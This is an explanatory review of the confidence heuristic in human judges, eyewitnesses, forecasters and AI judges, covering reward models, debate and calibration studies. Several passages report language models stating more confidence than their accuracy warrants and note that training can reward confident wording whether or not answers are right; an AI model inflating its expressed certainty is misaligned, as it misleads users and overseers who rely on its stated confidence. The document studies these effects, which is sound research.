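# The confidence heuristic in human evaluators and in AI judges

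## What the confidence heuristic is and how AI judges can be compared with people

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's expressed confidence as a sign that the speaker is knowledgeable and right. Suppose someone asks for the first prime number above 50 and gets the answers "It is 53" and "I think it is 53." Both are correct, and they differ only in the words "I think." If a judge who must pick the better answer chooses the one without "I think" in far more than half of many such pairs, the wording has influenced the judge's choices.

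Psychologists first studied the confidence heuristic in people. Language models now do much of the same judging. They grade answers, choose between chatbot replies and score outputs used to train other models. If they favor confident wording, the models trained on their scores will learn to stop writing "I think", even when there is reason for doubt.

### Where the idea came from

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the heuristic in 1995 on purely theoretical grounds. *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman, 2025) explains that they assumed people express confidence in proportion to how certain they are, and listeners find a claim persuasive in proportion to the confidence expressed. Thomas and McFadyen proved from these assumptions that two people who want the same outcome, one of them better informed, will reliably reach the best joint choice.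 *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava has heard about both places from her sister and Ben knows nothing about either, so Ben does well to defer to Ava's more confident tone even if she never explains it.

The proof depends on the shared interest. A used-car dealer also knows more than the customer and also sounds sure, and the customer is right to be wary. (An AI system that earns its reward by winning an argument is arguably closer to the dealer than to Ava.)

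In 1996, Yates and colleagues proposed that people prefer forecasters who make extreme confidence judgments. Price and Stone tested this in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), using fictional financial advisers, and found that students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Price and Stone called this preference a "confidence heuristic", unaware that Thomas and McFadyen had already used the name.

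A rival account, the calibration hypothesis, holds that listeners who know how accurate a speaker is reward justified confidence and penalize unjustified confidence. Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker is and how often the speaker is right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that the two accounts predict the same behavior when listeners know nothing about accuracy, since someone who presumes good calibration will also trust the confident speaker. The predictions differ only when listeners have evidence about the speaker's record.

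### Confidence felt, confidence expressed, and accuracy

How sure a speaker is, how sure the speaker sounds, and whether the speaker is right are easily confused. The first two sometimes differed in a 2025 experiment by Pulford and colleagues, in which pairs of students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. The better-informed player could gain by misleading the other. Players with strong evidence felt surer (87 on a 100-point scale, against 73 with weak evidence). Speaking first is normally a sign of confidence, but on a substantial minority of trials these players tried to deceive their partners, mainly by withholding the correct answer at the start of the discussion.

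For a language model, "felt" confidence has to mean something measurable, such as the probability the model assigns to its answer or how often it repeats that answer when asked again. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared both measures with the hedges and numerical confidence scores that models write. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities were the best calibrated and the written scores the worst, with hedges in between. An "I think" in a chatbot's answer is therefore a rather poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right.

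Experiments also need to separate confidence from accuracy. Speakers who choose their own level of confidence are often more confident when they are more accurate, so listeners who follow confidence may be rational. Sah and colleagues varied the two independently, giving some participants a confident adviser who was wrong and others a hesitant adviser who was right.

### Markers, judges and training

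An epistemic marker is a phrase that shows how sure the speaker is. A strengthener, such as "I am certain", expresses certainty. A hedge, which some papers call a weakener, expresses doubt, as in "I'm not sure, but". An answer with neither is a plain statement. The distinction between a plain statement and a strengthener matters because a judge may penalize hedges without favoring strengtheners.

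An AI judge is a language model that grades a single answer (pointwise judging) or chooses between two answers or arguments (pairwise judging). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice, and also described a version in which the judge sees a reference solution. Developers use AI judges to measure performance, supply feedback during training and label data, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025).

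Preference data are records of which of two AI answers a human rater chose. AI judges can make this choice instead, and many datasets now rely on them.

A reward model learns from preference data to score answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it as typically a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one, so whatever influenced the raters' choices can also influence the score.

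Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that score to train another model, which produces answers for the reward model to score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. When an AI judge, rather than people, supplies the preferences, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard to check directly. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that the judge may be a human or a weaker model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the weaker judge's verdict serves as a reward label, so any bias the judge has toward confident arguments would directly affect training.

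### Why a human baseline is needed

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers from job interviews. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276. This gap may well be a bias, but it doesn't show whether replacing a human interviewer with a model makes things worse, better or no different, because human interviewers might mark hesitant candidates down by as much or more.

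The human effect also has to be measured on the same material as the AI judge's, because it varies a good deal and there is no single figure to compare against. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which introduced the EMBER benchmark, had people mark answers as correct or incorrect with a reference answer in front of them. Their accuracy barely changed, at 87.3% on plain statements, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with hedges. By contrast, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that the assertiveness of an AI answer biased crowdworkers' judgments of its factuality. The effect also differs between people, and Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

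High overall agreement with people doesn't show how much an AI judge favors confident answers either. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. If GPT-4 and people both favor confident answers, some of their agreement will come from that shared bias. Their disagreements could also be mostly about hedged answers, and the overall agreement rate would be the same.

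### The measures

The tie preference is how often a judge picks the more confident of two equally correct answers. A judge indifferent to confidence scores 50%. The experimenter has to force a choice, or at least set a rule for counting declared ties, and show each pair in both orders, because position alone can sway an AI judge. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases.

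The reversal rate is how often a judge picks a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. In one EMBER example, the correct answer opens with "I'm not sure" and gives 53 as the first prime above 50, while the wrong answer gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty". Labels in this literature need checking. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) illustrates what it calls confidence bias with the claim "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously". The correct rival answer is labeled "hedged" but contains no hedge, so the pair tests a strengthener against a plain statement rather than against a hedged one.

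For pointwise judging the useful measure is the loss of accuracy when a correct answer is hedged: the share of correct answers the judge accepts in plain form, minus the share it accepts once someone has added a hedge. The restriction to correct answers is important. In EMBER, the small open model Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 47.8% when they were hedged. On GPT-4's incorrect answers its accuracy went up, from 46.8% to 87.2%. The model had not become better at spotting errors. It had become readier to mark anything hedged as wrong, and an average over both groups would have concealed part of that. (EMBER's human figures are such an average, so they could hide a slight harshness toward hedges.)

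Experiments on people often use numerical advice. The standard measure in those experiments is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the adviser's, divided by the distance between the two estimates. Someone who guesses that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, hears 170 from an adviser and settles on 165 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

### Separating confidence from correctness and length

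Most real ratings don't come as matched pairs. The more confident answer may also be right more often, or longer, and a judge who seems to like confidence may be responding to either. A regression estimates the pull of each feature with the others held fixed. For a judge choosing between answers A and B:

P(judge picks A) = σ(a + b·C + c·E + d·L)

C is 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is, and 0 if both or neither are. E is the expressed confidence of A minus that of B, and L is the difference in their lengths. The constant a accounts for any preference for the first position. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50%.

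This is an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model for paired comparisons. Most reward models are also based on it, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style terms to the Bradley–Terry model for a website where users vote between two anonymous AI answers. They divide the length difference by the combined length, so a 20-word difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Length was the dominant style factor, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) likewise found it to be the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings. Because hedging adds words, a judge that favors long answers and dislikes hedges could show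 no net effect of hedging in its raw choices.

Expressed confidence is harder to put on a scale than length. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase conveyed, and the range for English phrases averaged about 23 percentage points. Japanese speakers assigned lower values to high-certainty phrases than speakers of the other languages. A single scale also treats adding "I am certain" as the opposite of adding "I think". *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for describing what human raters reward, codes confident statements and admissions of uncertainty as separate traits. A careful regression likewise gives strengtheners and hedges separate coefficients.

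The measures can be calculated from the coefficients. The table shows three invented judges, assuming that the statements in each pair are equally long and that their position has no effect. E is 1 when a plain statement is paired with a hedged one.

| Judge | b (correctness) | c (confidence) | Tie preference | Reversal rate | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
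| Ignores confidence | 2 | 0 | 50% | 12% | 0 points |
| Favors confidence | 2 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 15 points |
| Favors confidence, knows the subject better | 4 | 1 | 73% | 5% | 3 points |

The first judge still picks the confident wrong answer 12% of the time, only because it doesn't know the material. A reversal rate therefore means little until we subtract the errors the judge makes when both answers are plain. The last judge prefers confident answers exactly as much as the second does, but this preference rarely leads it to the wrong answer.

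A regression on existing human ratings can still mislead. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational, and that something unmeasured, such as careful reasoning, may make an answer both longer and better. A stronger design changes only the answer's wording. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) formalizes this approach by submitting a response to the judge twice, the second time with one modification, and comparing the verdicts.

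### Inherit, amplify or differ

An AI judge inherits the human effect if, on the same answers, its measures move in the same direction as people's and by about the same amount. A clearly weaker effect in the same direction is best called partial inheritance. The AI judge amplifies the effect if its measures move in the same direction but further, and differs if they move in another direction or if other cues trigger the effect. "Inherit" here means that the effects match, not that human ratings caused the AI judge's effect, since a model could acquire the same leaning from ordinary text.

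AI judges can amplify a human bias. For example, people prefer longer answers, and AI judges prefer them even more strongly, according to work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. GPT-4V, a model that reads images as well as text, may instead differ from people in how it treats confidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset that GPT-4V had rated and found that, among response pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. This is the reverse of the confidence heuristic, but cautious descriptions of an image may also be more accurate. We would need human ratings of the same pairs to know whether people would have chosen differently.

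The result of the comparison can depend on the measure. If people resembled the second judge in the table and the AI judge resembled the third, the AI judge would have the same tie preference as people but would choose confident wrong answers far less often. The result can also depend on sample size. With 100 pairs each for people and the AI judge, two tie preferences near 50% must differ by roughly 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation; with 1,000 pairs each, 4 or 5 points are enough. A small study that finds "no difference" between people and an AI judge may have had too few pairs to detect one.

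## When a speaker's confidence is good evidence of accuracy

It can be reasonable for a judge to favor confident answers. If speakers tend to sound surer when they are right, their tone is evidence of accuracy, and a judge who ignored it would choose worse answers. How much weight the tone deserves depends on the speaker, and a judge can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

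### A worked example

Suppose a speaker answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The speaker sounds confident in 80% of the right answers, which makes 48, and in 40% of the wrong ones, which makes 16. So 48 of the 64 confident answers are right, or 75%. Of the 36 hedged answers only 12 are right, or 33%. As a formula:

P(right | confident) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

The calculation is easier in odds. Before the listener hears the speaker's tone, the odds that an answer is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Confidence is twice as common among this speaker's right answers as among the wrong ones, so it doubles the odds to 3, a 75% chance that the answer is right. Hedging is a third as common among the right answers as among the wrong ones (20% against 60%), so it cuts the odds to 0.5, a 33% chance. These multipliers, 2 and 1/3, are called likelihood ratios.

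Tone helps even more when a judge has to choose between two answers. Suppose two independent speakers of this kind disagree and exactly one is right. If one sounds confident and the other hedges, the confident one is right six times out of seven. A judge who knows nothing about the subject can't do better than following the confidence heuristic.

The speaker's overall record still matters. If a speaker has the same habits of speech but gets only 30 of 100 answers right, a confident answer is right just 46% of the time. The judge's own knowledge matters too. Someone who has checked an answer and is 99% sure it is correct should still be 97% sure after noticing the hedge. On these numbers, a hedge should change a judge's verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" only if the judge was less than 75% sure beforehand. In EMBER, hedges led Llama-3-8B to reject about half of the correct answers, which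 was a sensible use of evidence only if the model's confidence in the unhedged versions was already fairly low.

### What happens when speakers want to be believed

Now suppose the speaker learns to sound confident all the time. The speaker knows no more than before, so a confident answer is right 60% of the time, the same as any answer. A listener who still expects confident answers to be right 75% of the time overestimates the speaker's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

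If the speaker inflates confidence by dropping half of the hedges at random, confident answers are right 66% of the time, and the remaining hedged answers are still right only 33% of the time. Confidence becomes less informative, but hedges remain as informative as they were, which will matter for eyewitnesses.

Sounding confident takes no effort, so speakers have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. The listener in the example gives a confident answer 75% credence and a hedged one 33%, so leaving out "I think" raises the listener's credence by 42 percentage points, whether or not the answer is right. A speaker who only wants to be believed will never hedge. Listeners may eventually notice and go back to 60% credence, at which point they learn nothing from a speaker's confidence. Until then, an honest speaker who hedges is believed less than a rival who doesn't.

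A penalty for confident errors can change this. Suppose a listener who catches a confident error lowers their trust in the speaker by 100 points on the same scale, but doesn't penalize hedged errors. If the listener catches every error, a speaker who is 90% sure expects to lose 10 points by sounding confident and to gain 42, and so should sound confident. A speaker who is 40% sure expects to lose 60 and does better to hedge. The break-even point is about 58%, so sounding confident is again evidence of how sure the speaker is. But if the listener catches only one error in five, the expected loss can't exceed 20 points, and the speaker should always sound confident.

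Strategic speakers sometimes hold back what they know instead of exaggerating, as the deceptive players mostly did in the experiment by Pulford and colleagues. A language model can inflate its confidence without any intention to deceive if its training rewards confident wording whether or not the answer is right.

### Eyewitnesses

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether confident eyewitnesses are more accurate. *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence* (Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth, 1989) cites surveys from the early 1980s in which 56% of jurors, 73% of police officers and 75% of prosecutors believed that they are, but only 40% of defense attorneys did.

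Smith and her co-authors thought the majority was wrong. They showed 96 students slides of a car hitting a pedestrian, then asked them 38 two-choice questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.14 across different witnesses and 0.17 across answers from the same witness, so confidence accounted for only 2 or 3% of the variation in accuracy. Results like these persuaded courts. New Jersey, for example, began instructing juries that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

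*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) argues that this pessimism rested partly on the wrong statistic. A 1995 analysis of 30 experiments had found an average correlation of 0.41 between confidence and accuracy among witnesses who picked someone from a lineup. A correlation of that size can go with a large gap in accuracy. The invented speaker in the worked example also has a correlation of 0.41, and 75% of that speaker's confident answers were correct, compared with 33% of the hedged ones.

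The correlation between confidence and accuracy also depends on how often people hedge. Suppose a speaker is right 90% of the time when confident and 30% when hedging. If the speaker hedges on half of all answers, the correlation is 0.61. If the speaker hedges on one answer in fifty, it is 0.27, even though confident and hedged answers are each as likely to be right as before. A juror wants to know how often witnesses this confident are right, which a correlation doesn't measure.

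Wixted and Wells calculated accuracy separately for each level of confidence. They used mock-crime studies, in which participants watch a staged or filmed crime and later try to identify the culprit in a lineup. Across 15 studies with comparable scales, witnesses who picked the suspect with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time. Those who picked the suspect with 0–20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

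The 97.1% owes a good deal to the lineup itself. A proper lineup mixes one suspect with at least five fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. Wixted and Wells leave out witnesses who pick a filler, because the police already know that those witnesses are wrong. When the culprit is absent from a six-person lineup, only about one mistaken pick in six lands on the suspect, and the other five drop out of the count. By this arithmetic, if confident witnesses are right 85% of the time when filler picks count as errors, they are right about 97% of the time when filler picks don't count. Ordinary listeners have no fillers to catch a speaker's errors, so 85% is the better guide to how reliable a confident memory is. (In one large experiment that counted filler picks, accuracy rose from 26.6% at the lowest confidence to 84.9% at the highest, which is still a strong relationship.)

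The newer analysis doesn't quite overturn the older result either, because Wixted and Wells included only studies of face recognition, whereas the students in the 1989 experiment answered questions about the details of an accident. Confidence may be a good guide to whether a witness has recognized the right face but a poor guide to whether the witness remembers the details.

#### How witnesses become overconfident

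These accuracy figures also assume that the police ran the lineup properly. Wixted and Wells list five requirements. The lineup must have only one suspect, and that person must not stand out. The officer running it must not know which person is the suspect, must warn the witness that the culprit may be absent, and must record the witness's confidence as soon as the witness makes an identification.

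Confident witnesses make many more errors when the suspect stands out. In a 2016 experiment by Colloff and colleagues, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. Highly confident witnesses were right about 66% of the time when only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, and about 86% of the time when everyone had it or the experimenters had covered that part of every face. Even 86% is well below the usual figure for fair lineups, and Wixted and Wells had no obvious explanation for it.

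Events after the identification can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy just as much. A remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses by about one standard deviation, a large effect. It raises the confidence of accurate witnesses less, so the two groups become harder to tell apart. Witnesses who hear such a remark also forget that they were unsure before it.

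Ronald Cotton spent more than ten years in prison for a rape he didn't commit, largely because the victim, Jennifer Thompson, confidently identified him at his trial in 1985. When she first looked at his photograph, she hesitated for nearly five minutes, then told the police "I think this is the guy." After the police gave her encouraging feedback, she grew more certain. Fifteen years after the trial, she recalled being completely confident from the start.

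By 2016, DNA testing had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in more than 70% of them. In the cases that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined, every mistaken witness was confident at trial, but most had been unsure at the first identification. These cases came to light because the witnesses were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often confident witnesses are right. But a court that heard only the final statement missed the initial "I think", which was informative, as the remaining hedges were in the example of partial inflation. Wixted and Wells argue that low confidence at the first identification signals a high risk of error regardless of how well the police ran the lineup.

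#### Real police lineups and poor viewing conditions

In real cases nobody can be sure who is guilty, so researchers estimate accuracy indirectly. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, compared a statistical model of 348 lineups run by the Houston police with a laboratory study of 6,230 people by Ayala and colleagues. Both gave an accuracy of about 97% for highly confident suspect identifications, assuming that half of all lineups contain the culprit.

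In Houston, though, the model estimated that only 35% of lineups contained the culprit. By Bayes' rule, applying this lower base rate to the laboratory averages from the 15 studies reduces high-confidence accuracy from 97% to about 95%, but low-confidence accuracy from 64% to about 49%.

Researchers still disagree about whether confidence is a good guide when the witness had a poor view. Ayala and colleagues simulated viewing distances from 10 to 210 feet. At 10 feet, a third of participants picked the suspect with high confidence. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did, and those few were right 89% of the time. Most people seem to have realized they hadn't seen the face well and lowered their confidence. But in an experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, confident witnesses who had viewed the culprit from 20 meters were right only 63% of the time. Wixted and Mickes reply that this figure comes from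 about 19 identifications, so a few careless participants could have produced it. That is a fair point, but it also means there is too little evidence on very poor views to settle the dispute.

Wixted and Mickes reject the slogan "confidence trumps all". How quickly a witness decides and how the witness explains the choice also help to separate accurate identifications from mistaken ones. When the police show a witness only the suspect, the accuracy of high-confidence identifications falls to about 80%.

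### Forecasters

Unlike eyewitnesses, who usually testify once, forecasters can make hundreds of predictions and find out how each one turned out, which ought to help them match their confidence to their accuracy. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over three years, the volunteers gave probabilities for the outcomes of 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election.

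On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. That gap of about 2 points is small compared with the typical overconfidence of 9 points reported in a review of laboratory studies. An earlier long-term survey of political experts had also found persistent overconfidence.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on half of all days, someone who predicts a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. But the tournament's forecasters used the whole range of probabilities, and their accuracy rose with their confidence across nearly the whole range.

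The exception was the 7.8% of forecasts in which the volunteer claimed to be absolutely certain. These came true 84% of the time, less often than forecasts at 95% confidence, which came true 90% of the time. The worst errors came from people who made extreme forecasts soon after a question opened, when they had little information.

Moore and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability that included a warning against overconfidence.

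| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

One hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the effect lasted for the rest of the tournament year. Working in teams mainly improved accuracy. It could have made calibration worse, since group discussion can increase overconfidence when the most confident members have the most influence. But these teams met only online, and the researchers encouraged members to give reasons and challenge one another.

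Scoring probably helped too. The researchers graded every forecast with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. In the simplest version, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so has an expected penalty of 0.21. Claiming 100% would raise it to 0.30. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, so they have a reason not to exaggerate their confidence.

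Everyone in the tournament received Brier scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed to the good calibration. The cash payments depended on taking part rather than on accuracy, so the incentive to be accurate was mostly a place on a public ranking. Still, these forecasters were trying to be accurate rather than to persuade a client, and their results may not carry over to pundits or financial advisers. Even in this setting, self-rated expertise had no strong relationship with accuracy or calibration.

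### Language models

A language model can write "I am certain" as easily as "I think". Either phrase is useful only if the model has some internal signal of how likely it is to be right and its wording reflects that signal.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested the second step on 30 models and 10 tasks. The models answered each question and rated their own confidence from 0 to 10. On the eight tasks with fixed answer options, the researchers compared the rating with the probability that the model had assigned to its chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135. (On the two tasks with free-form answers they compared the rating with how much the model's answers varied in meaning when it answered repeatedly.)

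As the eyewitness debate showed, a low correlation alone doesn't prove that confidence is useless. The correlation here was low partly because many models rated nearly every answer an 8 or a 10, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. But Zhang and colleagues also compared stated confidence with accuracy. The two differed by an average of 29 points in models that developers had trained further to follow instructions, compared with 19 points in the same kinds of models before that training. Adding criticism, praise or even irrelevant text to the prompt also raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their internal probabilities.

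A model's stated confidence can help to rank its answers even when a rating of 9 out of 10 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. In a small test, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 16 times. Taking the most common answer gave 73.1% accuracy. Weighting each answer by the model's confidence rating out of 10 raised this to 78.3%, and weighting by three verbal levels, such as "very confident", gave 75.3%.

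Judges usually encounter a confident tone rather than a number out of 10. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 assess political claims that journalists had already fact-checked, and measured how assertive its explanations sounded. Human readers and an automated scorer largely agreed about which explanations were assertive, but assertiveness was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty. When that certainty was low, the explanations were much too assertive. So readers can reliably recognize a confident tone but learn little from it about how certain the model is.

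Models are also surer of an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer. The answer appeared in the user's message in one version and as the model's own reply in the other. The researchers then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested all four options for each question, so the model hadn't necessarily chosen the answer attributed to it.

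Every model was more confident in the "own" answer, whichever way it was asked. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from phrases running from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models, and with the phrases it was 46 points for one version of Qwen3 and under 3 points for the largest Llama model. Calibration was also worse for "own" answers. In the terms of the worked example, raising confidence in right and wrong answers alike pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1, which makes confidence weaker evidence.

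Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore propose a simple remedy, showing the model its answer as though a user had written it and then asking how confident it is. This removes only part of the miscalibration, because most of it has other causes. On the same kind of questions, instruction training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but added 13.1 points to the gap between the models' answer probabilities and their accuracy. The usual chat format widened that gap by less than 3 more points. One possible cause of the increase from instruction training is the incentive described earlier, since previous research had found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct.

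Most of these results come from small or medium-sized open models. The results vary so much from model to model that the same figures may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

### What a well-informed judge should do

A judge assessing an eyewitness should ask how confident the witness was at the first identification and how the police ran it. High confidence at a fair lineup is strong evidence that the identification is accurate. Initial doubt should count against the identification even if the witness later becomes certain, and the witness's certainty in court should get almost no weight of its own.

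A judge can take probabilities from a forecaster with a long, scored record almost at face value, for example by using 70% when the forecaster says 70%. Claims of complete certainty are the exception. Based on the tournament's figures, the judge should treat them as about 85%.

The confidence heuristic works worst when an adviser profits from being believed and the adviser's errors rarely come to light. A judge should then start from how often such advisers are right and largely ignore how sure they sound. A hedge from such an adviser may deserve more attention, because the adviser had a reason to leave it out.

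For a language model, the sensible starting point is its accuracy on similar questions. Its tone should count only after a checked sample of its answers shows that the confident ones are right more often. To update the starting figure, Bayes' rule needs only the rates of confidence among the right answers and among the wrong answers in that sample. These rates apply only to that model. When two models disagree, one may sound surer simply because it sounds sure about everything.

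When experimenters add "I am certain" or "I think" to answers at random, the wording carries no information about correctness, but a judge who doesn't know this may be applying a rule that works well elsewhere. A mild preference for the more confident of two equally correct answers could be a reasonable habit, but choosing a confident wrong answer over a correct one is much harder to excuse when the judge can check the answer.

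## Experiments in which listeners cannot check the speaker

When listeners can't check an answer, they judge it mostly by what they already know and how the speaker sounds. In experiments of this kind, they usually trust a speaker less for saying "I'm not sure." But they generally don't mind if the speaker gives a probability or a range of outcomes, and sometimes they prefer it.

### Two financial advisers

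Students preferred overconfident financial advisers in all three of Price and Stone's experiments. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, two advisers estimated the chances that each of 24 fictional stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, but both were right about the same number of stocks.

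Advisers can differ in confidence and still be equally accurate, because a forecast counts as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%. If one adviser gives a stock a 70% chance of rising and another gives it 90%, both are right if it rises and wrong if it falls. If 70% of such stocks rise, the first adviser is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 20 points. Their average Brier penalties would be 0.21 and 0.25, so a client would do better with the first adviser.

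Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser. This is a tie preference of about 67%, although they chose between advisers rather than single answers.

In Price and Stone's second and third experiments, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought each adviser was. In the third, it also affected how many correct calls the students thought each adviser had made, and both impressions were related to which adviser the students preferred. Stone's explanation is that people take extreme confidence as a sign that someone is often right, and therefore knowledgeable.

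The order of those steps is an inference, because the experimenters varied only the advisers' confidence. The students may have first formed a general liking for the overconfident adviser and then credited that adviser with more correct calls. The stocks were also imaginary. Still, Sah and colleagues likewise found that when listeners had no feedback, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate.

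### Partners with different evidence

In 2018 Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic in conversations between pairs of students, with real money at stake. On most trials, one partner had strong evidence about the right answer and the other had weak evidence. Neither could see the other's evidence. In the first two experiments, each partner earned 40 pence if both chose the right answer and 20 pence if both chose the same wrong one. If they disagreed, neither earned anything, so both wanted to agree, preferably on the right answer.

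In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick out a culprit from nine photographs. Each student had a facial composite, like those police make from a witness's description, but only one partner's composite closely resembled the culprit. They could talk for up to two minutes. In the second experiment, 82 students had to decide which of two geometric shapes was closer in size to a target. Partners didn't know that their targets differed slightly. The partner with weak evidence had a target midway in size between the two shapes, so could only guess. The third experiment used the same shapes with 78 students. Some pairs talked face to face, and others typed messages from separate rooms.

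| Experiment | Both chose the answer the strong evidence favored | Both chose another answer | Disagreed | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 60.9% | 31.9% | 7.1% | 0.51 |
| Shapes | 85.8% | 7.9% | 6.3% | 0.94 |
| Shapes, in person or by text | 84.8% | 9.6% | 5.6% | 0.88 |

The last column gives the size of the effect of evidence on persuasion. Partial η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in an outcome that one factor explains, after excluding the variation that other factors explain. By a common rule of thumb, a value of 0.14 or more is large.

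On this measure the effect was much stronger for shapes than for faces, partly because shapes are easier to guess. In a pilot study, people working alone chose the right shape 53% of the time with weak evidence and 90.5% of the time with strong evidence. If one person with weak evidence and one with strong evidence never spoke, both would be right about 48% of the time (0.53 × 0.905), so discussion added about 38 percentage points. For faces, the pilot figures were 7% and 73%, so both would find the culprit about 5% of the time without speaking, and discussion added about 56 points.

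Partners with strong evidence also rated their confidence higher than partners with weak evidence did (70 versus 57 out of 100 for faces, and 84 versus 68 for shapes). But both partners gave these ratings after the discussion, when the partner with weak evidence had usually adopted the other's answer.

Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence rather than the confidence, so their results don't isolate the effect of a confident tone. A student with a good composite could describe the culprit's ears or eyebrows as well as sound confident, and a student who could only guess had no reason to resist. The transcripts do show some people following confidence directly. In one pair, a student was 75 to 80% sure of photograph 7, and the partner gave way because this was "a lot higher than me."

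#### What happened when the partners typed

Pulford and colleagues expected typing to weaken the effect, because it removes facial expressions and tone of voice. They found no significant difference between typing and face-to-face conversation (p = 0.78). With only 39 pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but pairs who typed still clearly tended to choose the answer supported by strong evidence.

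This matters for research on written answers, where readers see only the words. If the heuristic had depended on a firm voice or a steady gaze, we would have little reason to expect it in people who rate chatbot answers.

But the typing pairs rarely discussed how sure they were. Instead, the partner with strong evidence usually suggested an answer first. Across both channels, students suggested an answer first on 73% of trials when they had strong evidence and on 27% when they had weak evidence. Those who did so more often also persuaded their partners more often (the correlation was 0.40 when their evidence was strong and 0.43 when it was weak). Merely speaking first was not significantly linked to persuasion. People who spoke first without giving an answer were often asking for one, as in "So which one do you think?"

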